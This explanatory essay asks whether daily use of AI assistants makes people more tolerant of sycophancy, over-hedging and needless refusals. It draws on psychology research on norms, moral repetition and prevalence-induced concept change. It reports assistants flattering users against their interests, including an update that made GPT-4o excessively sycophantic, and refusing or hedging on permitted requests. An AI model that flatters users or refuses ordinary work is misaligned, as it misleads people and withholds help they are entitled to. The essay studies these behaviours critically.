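# How getting used to today's AI assistants shapes what the public counts as misbehavior

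## From familiar behavior to public standards: the question and its parts

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks when someone asks in ordinary language. People who use them every day repeatedly encounter flattery, heavily caveated answers, refusals and confidently stated mistakes. This exposure may affect how much of this behavior the public considers normal, which could then shape the rules companies write for their models, the complaints users make and the laws governments pass. Researchers in psychology, marketing and the philosophy of norms have studied parts of this question, usually in contexts other than AI, but no study has traced the whole path from daily use to a changed rule.

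Suppose a woman who has never used an AI assistant gives one her plan for a café. The rent alone exceeds anything the café could plausibly earn. The assistant replies that the plan is thoughtful and has real potential, and suggests a livelier name. She takes this as an assessment, and feels misled when an accountant later points out the rent. Her brother has used the same assistant daily for two years. Given the same reply, he would skim past the praise, because he knows the assistant opens that way, and ask for everything wrong with the plan.

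The two of them have different baselines, meaning the level of a behavior that a person treats as normal and judges departures against. It is harder to tell what the brother thinks of the praise. His standards have changed only if he has decided that an assistant ought to talk this way. He may instead have stopped noticing the praise, or he may expect it and discount it.

### Flattery, caveats and refusals

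Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Replying "What a thoughtful plan" to a woman whose café cannot cover its rent is an example. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish agreeing with false facts ("Yes, Sydney is the capital of Australia") from agreeing with bad reasoning ("Yes, one failed exam could ruin your plans") and from stoking a feeling ("Anyone would be as furious at that colleague as you are"). The café reply is agreement with bad reasoning. They also distinguish sycophancy from factual error, since a flattering answer may contain nothing false. That probably makes it harder for users to learn from experience. Anyone can look up the capital of Australia, but the woman with the café has no similar way to check the reply before the rent is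 due.

Hedging means qualifying an answer with caveats, disclaimers or statements of uncertainty, as in "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives." Refusing means declining all or part of a request, as in "Sorry, I can't help with that."

Either a caveat or a refusal can be the right response. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and finally a confident wrong answer. So OpenAI wants the assistant to add a caveat when an answer is uncertain. But it lists the line about a complex question as a violation in an example where the user asked whether it is all right for tall people to play sports. Similarly, OpenAI approves of a flat "can't help" when a user probes for confidential instructions, but marks a similar brush-off as a violation when a user has asked for the story of Tiananmen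 Square.

Misbehavior here means assistant behavior that people judge wrong or unacceptable, not merely disappointing. Someone might find a dull answer disappointing but think it wrong for an assistant to help talk her into a ruinous lease. Under this definition, the amount of misbehavior can rise or fall even when the assistant's answers stay the same, because people's standards can change.

OpenAI has published a model specification, a document on how a company's models should behave. In it, OpenAI asks for a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent, Askell and Carlsmith also tell the model to avoid sycophancy, and they reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". Companies revise these documents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should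 handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

Both companies, then, already condemn these habits in their published documents, but a model can still show them. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic while the company's own specification prohibited sycophancy. Users presumably form their baselines from the behavior they encounter, regardless of what the documents say.

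### Noticing less, seeing it coming, accepting it

"Getting used to" an assistant's flattery can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

One is habituation, a weakening reaction to something met repeatedly. The medical review *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition, which Rankin and colleagues gave in 2009: "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", excluding declines caused by tired senses or muscles. On that account the response can recover over time, so a month away from the assistant could help show whether the brother has only habituated. If he has, the praise should grate again when he comes back, but if he has changed his mind about what assistants ought to do, the break should make little difference.

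Another is a change in predictive expectation, a belief about what an assistant will do. There is also a change in normative expectation, a belief about what an assistant ought to do. Marketing researchers made this distinction for banks and hotels long before chatbots. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Service Quality*, Boulding, Kalra and colleagues treat a customer's perception of a service as depending on the latest encounter and on prior expectations of what *will* happen and what *should* happen. One person's two expectations can differ widely. The brother can be certain that the praise is coming and also think that a decent assistant would have mentioned the rent.

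Junk email shows that people can get used to a behavior without approving of it. Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007), a survey of American adults, found that 37% of email users were getting more spam in their personal accounts, up from 28% two years earlier. Yet the share who called spam a big problem had fallen from 25% in 2003 to 18%, and the share who said it was no problem at all had risen from 16% to 28%. Users clearly expected spam, since 71% relied on filters from their email provider or employer. But 63% still said spam made email unpleasant or annoying, and 55% said it had made them trust email less, about the same as four years before. Lawmakers had also acted despite spam's familiarity, and the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on junk email, had taken effect in 2004.

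People can become less annoyed by spam without getting used to it. Pew attributed the fall in annoyance partly to a drop in pornographic spam, which upset people most, and partly to users getting better at dealing with the rest. Someone may mind spam less because a filter catches it, just as an AI user may mind compliments less because they have told the assistant in its settings to skip them.

So far this concerns one person and one assistant, but public standards also depend on what people believe about everyone else. A descriptive norm is a belief about how common a behavior is ("all these assistants flatter you"). An injunctive norm is a belief about what others approve or disapprove of ("nobody minds"). The term "normative expectation" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses it for what a person believes *others* think ought to happen, and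 calls the person's own view a "personal normative belief." In marketing, a normative expectation is the user's own view of what ought to happen. The marketing sense is the useful one for assistants, and under it, beliefs about other people's views count as injunctive norms.

A behavior can be universal without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. Similarly, an assistant that opens every answer with a compliment has established only a pattern. The worry is that people tend to infer rules from patterns. According to *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the same encyclopedia, people, especially children, learn much of what they know about local norms without deliberate teaching, and they use the norms they adopt to evaluate behavior. Experiments on human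 conduct suggest that people approve of a behavior somewhat more when it is common, but applying this finding to assistants is an inference, since an assistant is not a neighbor whose conduct one might copy.

Du and colleagues also note that chat with an assistant usually happens one to one, with no bystanders. When someone flatters the boss in a meeting, others can roll their eyes, and everyone present learns something about how much flattery is acceptable. Only the woman who asked for the café reply sees it. Many users could each dislike the flattery while assuming that everyone else enjoys it, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance.

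### From one user's habits to everyone's rules

For familiarity to shape public standards, four things have to happen in sequence:

1. Exposure changes expectations.
2. Expectations change judgments of misbehavior.
3. Judgments reach companies and governments as ratings, complaints and votes.
4. The resulting rules change the behavior people meet next.

People are mostly exposed to an assistant's defaults, the behavior it shows when the user changes no setting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Users who never state one see only the defaults, so whoever chooses them has a large influence on the baseline. People also use many versions of a product over time, which makes drift possible, meaning a slow change in assistant behavior in one direction across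 versions. If people compare each version with the last one they used, an assistant could come to compliment them much more without any single release seeming worth a complaint.

Whether expectations then change judgments depends heavily on which kind of expectation has changed. A user who foresees a flattering reply may be less upset by it and still call it wrong. For the judgment to soften, either the normative expectation must change or the original judgment must have rested largely on surprise. The second is quite possible, since part of what angered the woman with the café was that she had not known to discount the praise.

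Complaints and preference data give companies different evidence of how people judge assistants. Complaining takes effort, so complaints tend to come from people who are already fairly annoyed. Preference data are human ratings of answers, or choices between them, that companies use to train and compare models. Providing them takes almost no effort, but they may not show how people think assistants should behave. Someone may pick the warmer of two answers because she liked the compliment, even though she thinks assistants shouldn't flatter people. The company would then learn which answer she preferred, but not that she objects to flattery.

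The last step completes a feedback loop. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes users and chatbots changing each other until neither is responding to the same partner as before. In its account, users signal preferences through ratings, feedback and configuration choices, and they learn which phrasings work and how to get around a chatbot's limits. This makes the process hard to measure, because a change in users' reactions could come from the users or from the product.

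Current AI behavior may also shape standards directly, even if no user becomes more tolerant of it. OpenAI writes that it usually aims its specification "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present", between a description of how its models behave now and a distant ideal. A standard that close to current behavior could carry today's habits into tomorrow's rules. However, the company credits public feedback with many of its revisions and argues that a published target helps people tell a bug from a feature. For example, the brother could learn from the specification that OpenAI says it does not want the praise he takes for granted.

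### The opposite possibility

Experience might equally make people harder to please. On this rival hypothesis, daily use teaches users what an assistant can do, each better model raises the standard they judge by, and habits they once excused as quirks of a new technology start to look like faults. The brother knows that the assistant can find the flaw in the café plan, because it does so whenever he asks, so he has better grounds than his sister for thinking it should have done so unprompted.

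*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows for something like this. It holds that assistants should largely act in line with users' expectations, and that the norms involved may change as a user understands the assistant better and forms informed preferences about what it should and should not do. The reference to informed preferences distinguishes acting in line with expectations from merely being unsurprising. If the two meant the same thing, flattery would be a fault when the newcomer receives it but acceptable when her brother does, and the familiarity hypothesis would become a design rule.

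The history of smoking gives the rival view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites smoking in public without asking permission as a well-established practice that became unacceptable, even though people had long been used to other people's smoke.

The two hypotheses predict different things at each link:

| Link | Familiarity makes people more tolerant | Experience makes people more demanding |
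|---|---|---|
| Exposure to expectations | With use, people come to think more flattery, hedging or refusal is proper, as well as likely | With use, people foresee these habits just as well but think less of them is proper |
| Expectations to judgments | People who expected a reply judge it more mildly than people who did not | People who know the assistant can do better judge the same reply more harshly |
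| Judgments to institutions | Complaints and poor ratings fall while the behavior stays the same | Complaints and poor ratings rise while the behavior stays the same or improves |
| Rules to behavior | New rules settle near current behavior or permit more of it | New rules forbid behavior that earlier ones let pass |

Several of these observations can mislead. If a survey finds daily users more tolerant than newcomers, the reason might only be that people who cannot stand flattery stopped using the assistants. Ruling that out requires following the same people over time or randomly assigning people to more or less exposure. Falling complaints are ambiguous, as the spam figures were, because the product may have improved or users may have found a setting that helps. Tighter rules could result from a scandal or a lawsuit without any general rise in what users demand.

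Different hypotheses may hold for different behaviors. People might grow tolerant of flattery, which does them no immediate harm, and lose patience with refusals, which interrupt their work. Familiarity could also lead the same person to judge a behavior more harshly but complain about it less. A daily user who knows how to get a blunt answer has little reason to file a complaint about flattery, even if she thinks worse of it than she did in her first week. A company that counted complaints would conclude that she no longer minded.

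## How common behavior comes to seem acceptable

The brother in the café example can expect his assistant's praise without thinking it proper, but people often come to accept behavior they expect. What is common shapes their sense of what is normal, they assume that other people approve of what is normal, and they sometimes come to approve of it themselves. The evidence is much better for the first two steps than for the last, and nearly all of it concerns how people judge other people, not machines.

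### Between the average and the ideal

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. For television, the guessed average was 4.00 hours, the ideal 2.34 and the normal 3.03, so in effect people thought the average person watches an abnormal amount. The gap was wider for lying, with a guessed average of about 24 lies a week and a normal number of about 8.

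Bear and Knobe then predicted the amounts people called normal from the amounts they called average and ideal, using logarithms because the quantities ranged from a few computer crashes to thousands of calories. The average had a weight of 0.70 and the ideal 0.33. What people call normal therefore depends mostly on what they think happens and partly on what they think should happen. The same mix may matter in law, where courts ask what is "reasonable".

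On a log scale, a weight works roughly as an exponent. If the perceived average doubles and the ideal stays put, the normal amount grows by a factor of 2 to the power 0.70, or about 1.62, which is a rise of 62 percent. (The published weights are standardized, meaning adjusted for how widely each set of answers varies. Refitting the model to the published figures without that adjustment gives a weight of about 0.76 and a rise of 69 percent.)

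Suppose the brother thinks assistants open with a compliment in 4 replies out of 10, and regards 3 in 10 as normal. An update then doubles the compliments to 8 in 10. If flattery worked like the habits in the study and his ideal stayed the same, his idea of normal would rise to nearly 5 in 10. He would still find 8 excessive, but much less so than if his idea of normal had stayed at 3. If his ideal also doubled, his idea of normal would roughly double, and the new level would seem no more excessive than the old one did.

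These flattery figures are only an illustration. The weights come mostly from human habits, and they describe differences between 20 topics, not how one person's view of a single topic changes.

What counts as "a lot" may follow the average even more closely. Bear and Knobe asked 101 other people to rate various amounts as small or large, and found the point at which each quantity began to count as large. For that point, the average had a weight of 0.97 and the ideal 0.04. Bear and Knobe had centered the amounts on the average, which may have exaggerated its influence. But the result suggests that users could stop describing assistants as very flattering while still thinking that less flattery would be better.

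Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" to test whether people learn what is normal in this way. They showed 302 participants 100 pictures of stagnars of different lengths, for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. They varied the average length and the ideal length separately. When participants adjusted a slider to make a normal stagnar, both lengths influenced the result, with weights of 0.23 for the average and 0.32 for the ideal. Other participants, whom they asked for an *average* stagnar, did not shift their answers toward the ideal.

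In that experiment, the ideal mattered at least as much as the average, perhaps because every stagnar came with a grade. An assistant's compliments have no grades, so users get little feedback about their quality, and how often the compliments appear might have more influence on what users consider normal.

### From normal to right

Bear and Knobe say there is limited evidence that learning something is normal leads people to see it as good. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, propose a mechanism. When people wonder why a pattern exists, they usually think first of facts about the thing itself. For example, they suppose that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, when the better explanation is that sellers needed a flower they could import in bulk in February. Explaining the custom by the beauty of roses makes it seem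 natural and therefore right, whereas the import explanation shows that it could easily have been different.

In the first study, 122 adults read short factual passages about common practices, including one reporting that 94% of Americans eat pizza, and rated whether things should be that way. Those who preferred explanations of the "roses are beautiful" kind were more likely to think common practices were good, with a correlation of 0.30. Adjusting for education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world barely changed the result.

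By the same reasoning, users who think an assistant compliments them because it is supportive should find the compliments more fitting than users who think it does so because companies trained it on ratings from people who like compliments. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Children readily infer how people should behave from how they do behave. In experiments that the University of Michigan describes in *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, researchers introduced two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, with different habits, and then showed a Hibble who behaved like a Glerk. Children aged 4 to 13 thought this was bad, though less so as they got older. Adults did not, perhaps because the habits, such as taste in music, were morally neutral. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a review of how people process norms, reports that children justify such disapproval with phrases like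 "that's not allowed".

Adults seem to judge choices that affect others partly by how common those choices are. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, ran nine experiments that varied how common selfish and altruistic acts were. Participants watched a game in which players could invest money for the benefit of the whole group or keep it (Karolinska Institutet, *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is*, 2017). They always rated generosity above selfishness, but they judged either behavior more moral and less deserving of punishment when most players did it. The frequency of selfishness also affected whether participants would pay to punish it.

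Lindström and colleagues also simulated populations whose members judge by this rule, and found long periods of stability interrupted by sudden changes. This may be because people approve of whatever most others do, which keeps a common behavior common until enough people switch to an alternative and approval shifts to that instead. If this applied to assistants, public tolerance of flattery could stay the same for years and then change quickly in either direction.

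In these games, however, observers may excuse selfishness in a selfish group because it looks partly like self-protection, without having lowered their standards. A player who invests while everyone else keeps their money is likely to lose out. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* gives some support to this explanation. In a game where two players each choose whether to cooperate, participants mainly punished partners who betrayed them, whichever choice was more common. They punished betrayal more when most partners cooperated, but they did not punish cooperation nearly as much when it was the less common choice. Self-protection doesn't excuse an assistant that flatters, since it loses nothing by being the only candid one.

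The best evidence on what people actually infer from frequency comes from Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, who ran six studies with 2,671 people. Participants read about acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch. In five of the studies they rated each act, then read about it again with the news that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing it, and rated it again. The pooled effects of the 80% news, in standard deviations, were very uneven:

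| Belief | Change after learning that 80% do it |
|---|---|
| Most people would approve of this | +0.81 |
| Other people think this is moral | +0.47 |
| I would do this | +0.08 |
| I think this is moral | +0.007, not distinguishable from zero |

People who learned that an act was common became much more confident that others approved of it, but hardly changed their own views of it. Hearing the 20% figure did make people judge the acts slightly less moral, by 0.08 standard deviations. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* reports a similar result. After seeing a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighborhood, children changed their beliefs about how people there behave and adapted their own behavior to fit, but their views of what is right stayed the same.

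The findings of Deutchman and colleagues seem to contradict those of Lindström and colleagues, but the two groups studied different situations. Most adults already have firm views on stealing a coworker's lunch, and one statistic gives them little reason to change their minds. Players in an unfamiliar game have less basis for a judgment, and they watch the behavior happen round after round. People who use an assistant daily resemble the players in both respects, which is a reason to expect their standards to shift more than Deutchman and colleagues found. Still, the near-zero effect they found on people's own morals gives little support to the theory that familiarity changes standards.

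Their results fit pluralistic ignorance better, since people's beliefs about what others approve of moved a great deal while their own views barely changed.

Large surveys can't show whether thinking an act is common makes people more accepting of it. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on more than 35,000 people in 31 countries who rated how frequent and how justified they considered questionable acts, such as cheating on taxes. The two ratings tended to rise together. But people who see nothing wrong with cheating on their taxes may also assume that many others do it, so accepting an act could lead people to think it is common, rather than the other way around.

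### Harm moves less than manners

Frequency affected judgments of some kinds of acts more than others. Deutchman and colleagues compared how far people's ratings moved apart on a 100-point scale when they learned that 80% rather than 20% of people did something. The gap in people's own moral judgments was about 6 points larger for conventions, such as being quiet in a library, than for harms, such as stealing or mocking someone to their face. It was about 3 points larger for fairness, such as not cheating on a test, than for harms. People's own judgments of harmful acts, such as stealing lunches, became slightly harsher after they learned either figure.

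The distinction between harm and convention is weaker when people judge what others approve of. News that a harmful act was common still made participants think others approved of it more. Across all the acts, estimates of others' approval differed by 24 to 30 points between the two kinds of news, and the difference was only about 6 points larger for convention than for harm. Deutchman and colleagues suggest that frequency matters most where people are unsure what is appropriate. Most people learn early that hurting others is wrong, while conventions vary from group to group.

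If this carries over to assistants, people's standards for tone and caveats would probably change most easily, because no one grew up with a rule about whether software should open with a compliment or how often it should recommend seeing a professional. People would probably still think it wrong for an assistant to encourage a user to hurt himself, even if assistants did it often, though they might underestimate how many others agree.

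Flattery can be a matter of manners or of harm, depending on what is praised. "What a thoughtful plan" is a matter of manners when the plan is for a birthday party, but it can contribute to real harm when the plan is to sign a lease that will ruin someone. The brother, who discounts the praise, may see it as a matter of manners. His sister has seen the rent figures and is more likely to see it as harmful, and her standard should be harder to shift. Mistakes vary in a similar way, from a wrong release date for a film, which does little harm, to a wrong drug dose, which could kill someone.

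Changes in everyday norms are broadly consistent with such a boundary. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall, but less permissive for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behavior. However, commonness may not drive these changes. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Global directions of change in moral norms* that moral norms change because of arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. If so, one persuasive story about an assistant whose flattery led someone into bankruptcy could affect public standards more than years of compliments from assistants.

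### Do machines' habits create norms?

There is good reason to doubt that any of this applies to AI assistants. If 80% of the people in a library are talking, that is evidence about what many separate people find acceptable, whereas an assistant that pays a compliment in 80% of its replies mostly provides evidence about how one company trained it. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* points out that people can read a group's behavior as compliance with a norm or as a sign of what its members want. Neither reading fits a chatbot very well. However, users might reason that a company would drop the compliments if customers disliked them, and so still take frequency as a sign of approval.

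People also form ideas of what is normal for things other than humans. The stagnar was a tool, and one of Bear and Knobe's 20 quantities was computer crashes per month. People guessed an average of 4.78, an ideal of 0.50 and a normal of 1.60. The normal figure was about a third of the average, which is a fairly demanding standard for a machine, although each group had only about 30 people. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, a set of studies with 747 people, children said it was wrong even for an animal to behave unlike others of its kind.

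People may also treat AI systems as a single group. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found that people hold the actions of one AI against AIs in general. If so, a user who switches to another company's assistant could judge it by the behavior they got used to in the old one.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured norms for AI directly. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated every way of splitting £10 between two people. Half learned that a person was choosing the split, and half learned that a language model was choosing it on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm and not just their own taste. Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate. But for 8 of the 11 splits, they rated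 the model's choice less appropriate than the same choice by a human, by up to about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Niszczota and Antoniou's participants applied a norm from human life to a machine, and judged the machine more strictly than they judged people. This is some evidence against the idea that people learn what to expect of AI only from what AI does. But the researchers did not tell participants how models usually split money, so they did not test whether a common split would come to seem more acceptable.

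In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the link between familiarity and acceptance. They asked 589 American adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from drafting office emails to letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The uses people had more experience with were also the ones they found more acceptable (correlations between 0.68 and 0.73). For AI that organizations deploy, which people may not have chosen to encounter, individuals with more experience of a use also tended to find it more acceptable, though this link was weaker (median correlation 0.21).

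The familiarity hypothesis predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if people mostly used AI in ways they already approved of. Most of the questions were also about what people do with AI, not how an assistant behaves. Someone can become comfortable asking an assistant to draft emails and still object when it calls every draft brilliant.

None of these studies settles whether people infer norms for machines from what machines commonly do. Researchers could test this by adapting Deutchman and colleagues' design. They would show people an unfamiliar assistant that pays compliments in either 20% or 80% of its replies, then ask how often it will do so next time and how often it should. If the 80% group predicted more compliments than the 20% group but thought the assistant should give no more, frequency would have changed only their predictions. Telling some participants that the company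 chose the compliments, and others that users had asked for them, would show whether people's judgments depend on the frequency itself or on the approval they infer from it.

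## Repetition softens judgment, rarity can sharpen it

How often people come across a wrong can change how bad it seems, even if they learn nothing about how many others do it or approve of it. People who read about the same misdeed several times judge it slightly less harshly. But when clear cases of something bad become scarce, people may start counting milder cases as bad too. Researchers have tested both effects mostly on news stories, simple images and short written descriptions, so applying them to assistants is again an inference.

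### Reading about the same misdeed again

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found that participants judged a misdeed less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already seen a description of it. Its seven experiments had 3,301 participants and 73,265 observations, and the misdeeds included business misconduct, everyday wrongs and the sharing of fake news.

Effron's explanation is that people judge wrongs partly by how upset they feel, and each reading upsets them less. When Effron told participants to judge by reason and not emotion, the effect disappeared. Repetition may also make a misdeed seem more common, and therefore more acceptable, but Effron found only mixed support for this.

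In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2019) found that people thought it less unethical to publish and share fake headlines they had seen before. Orchinik and colleagues replicated that result in 2025.

In these laboratory experiments, only minutes passed between readings. *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) tested the effect in daily life. For 15 days, the researchers texted 607 American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the behavior was in eight of those headlines and eight new ones, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The repeated misdeeds averaged 79.40, compared with 80.85 for the new ones.

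The difference was small, about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory with similar headlines. Participants still thought the repeated misdeeds were very wrong.

The drop grew with the number of times participants had seen a headline, which was 2, 4, 8 or 16 including the final survey. Pillai and colleagues found that it followed a logarithmic curve:

drop in rating ≈ 0.80 × ln(number of views)

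Each doubling of views therefore lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, whether from one view to two or from eight to sixteen. Going from one view to sixteen lowers it by about 2.2 points. This may explain why Effron detected no further drop between the second and sixth reading, since the formula predicts a difference of less than one point.

Pillai and colleagues attributed 0.97 points of the average drop to reduced anger and 0.25 to the misdeeds seeming less unusual, although this kind of statistical breakdown cannot prove causation. Repetition also made the headlines more believable. Participants rated repeated headlines 51 out of 100 for truth on average and new ones 47, although all of them were false.

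People usually hear about real scandals from several sources, which could make a misdeed seem notorious and so increase condemnation. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this in five experiments with 3,939 people. In most cases, the dulling of emotion was the stronger influence. In one experiment, described in the paper's supplement, each repetition came from a different news outlet, and ratings of repeated misdeeds were still 1.87 points lower. But when the researchers highlighted over a million negative reactions to each repeated misdeed, repetition no longer reduced condemnation, though it still dulled people's feelings.

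### When clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied how people's judgments change as clear examples of something become rarer. In their first study, participants saw 1,000 dots one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For half the participants, dots from the blue half of the range gradually became rare. By the end, these participants were calling some dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue. Participants who saw a constant mix of colors hardly changed their answers.

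The researchers found the same pattern with faces and with proposals for scientific studies:

| What participants judged | Share of clear cases at the start and end | How judgments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 50%, then 6% | They called more purplish dots blue |
| Is this person a threat? | 50%, then 6% | They saw more neutral faces as threatening |
| Should this research go ahead? | 33%, then 4% | They rejected more ambiguous proposals |

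Of the three, judging the research proposals is the closest to judging assistants. An acceptable proposal asked volunteers to list cities they would like to visit, and a clearly unethical one asked them to lick frozen feces. An ambiguous one involved giving volunteers a plant that causes itching and telling them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the 84 students acting as reviewers became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

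Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. It persisted when they warned participants that blue dots would become less common, asked them to answer consistently, or offered $10 to the five most consistent people, though the shift was somewhat weaker with the bonus. It occurred whether the dots became rare gradually or all at once.

The effect also worked in reverse. When blue dots increased from 6% to 50%, participants became less likely to call in-between dots blue. That study had only 22 participants, but it is the most relevant to familiarity. By analogy, people who often encounter blatant flattery could stop counting mild flattery as flattery.

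Later research suggests that concept change is less universal than the first studies implied. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students whether statements described a mental illness. As clear symptoms became rare, students became more likely to say that other statements described one, but the effect was small and the study had only modest statistical power. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that the effect appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

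### Where people draw the line

A decision criterion is the point on a scale where a person starts to say "wrong". An assistant's replies, for example, could be ranked from candid to grossly flattering. A user might stop calling a particular reply wrong because it now seems less bad, or because the user has moved the criterion.

Repetition seems mainly to change how wrong people think a misdeed is, rather than whether they call it wrong. Suppose someone calls anything above 50 on the 100-point scale wrong. At the rate Pillai and colleagues found, sixteen views would lower a misdeed from 80 to about 78, still far above the line, while one that started at 51 would fall below it. The researchers did not measure where participants drew such a line, but the arithmetic suggests that repetition could change a verdict only in borderline cases.

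People seem to broaden a category when examples of it become rare. In one experiment, as blue dots became rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had previously called purple. One explanation is range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge something by its position between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among recent examples. If the worst cases disappear, a borderline one can become the worst that someone has seen recently. Albrecht and Spektor cite later work by Levari, who reduced or eliminated the effect by making the remaining clear cases more extreme. A few spectacular failures by AI assistants might therefore keep people from judging milder ones more harshly.

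Rarity can also make people miss things. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people searching simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives were much more likely to miss them when they became rare. In the dot experiments, by contrast, people became more willing to call a dot blue as blue dots became rarer.

Lyu and colleagues showed that feedback could explain the difference. They gave participants the dot task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% each time. Without feedback, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original study. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and missed some of the obviously blue ones.

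The results probably differ because people were correcting for different things. Without feedback, participants know only how often they answer "blue". When they notice they are saying it less, they may suspect they have become too strict and loosen their criterion. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. Once most dots are purple, most of those mistakes are false alarms, so participants become more cautious about saying "blue".

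Researchers calculate the criterion from the hit rate H, the share of real targets a person flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-targets the person flags:

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The criterion is positive when a person is reluctant to flag things and negative when they flag them readily. A separate quantity, z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person tells targets from non-targets.

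The following invented figures show how one user could flag flattering replies at three different criteria:

| Criterion | Flattering replies flagged | Fair replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (flags readily) | 93% | 31% |
| 0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 (reluctant) | 69% | 7% |

The user's ability to tell flattery from fair comment is the same in every row, but a user who moves from neutral to reluctant misses 31% of the flattery instead of 16%.

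This calculation requires knowing which replies really are flattering. Levari and colleagues could not use it on their own data, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue or an ambiguous proposal is unethical. Many disputes about an assistant's tone also lack an objectively correct answer.

The evidence that people miss rare things is stronger than the evidence that their concepts widen. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Reviewing earlier work, the researchers conclude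 that concepts change most reliably when people have no feedback, don't know how rare the target is and have no clear standard for identifying it.

### What to expect with assistants

If the repetition effect extends to AI, the tenth article about a chatbot praising a terrible business plan should anger readers less than the first, while making them more confident that such things happen. The change would probably be small, and visible public outrage could cancel the effect of repetition on how harshly readers condemn the failure. The effect would apply to repeated reports of the same failure, so a new kind of harm could still provoke as much anger as before.

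Concept change suggests instead that if companies remove the most blatant flattery, users might start objecting to a friendly opening line they once ignored. Complaints could then stay level even as assistants improved. This resembles the hypothesis that experience makes people more demanding, but users would object because they were comparing replies with a milder set of examples, not because they had learned more about what an assistant can do.

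Both effects could happen at once. Readers could tire of an old flattery scandal in the same months that users become more sensitive to mild compliments, because the readers are reacting to a familiar story and the users to borderline replies.

However, reading about a wrong is different from experiencing it. Participants in the repetition experiments read about what companies had done to other people, and they were upset from the start. The woman with the café plan felt no anger when the assistant praised it, so there was none for repetition to dull. If she received such praise every day, she might enjoy it less. Refusals are different too, because each one can take up the user's time, while rereading a headline takes almost none. People might get used to refusals, or their irritation might build up. We can't tell which from the headline experiments.

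Feedback is another important difference. The woman learned that the praise was misleading because an accountant looked at the rent, but most users never get such a correction. They may not find out that a plan was bad or an essay was weak, and if the plan fails, they may blame something else. Flattery seems to meet the conditions under which concept change is most reliable, because users rarely get feedback, do not know how common flattery is, and have no agreed standard for recognizing it.

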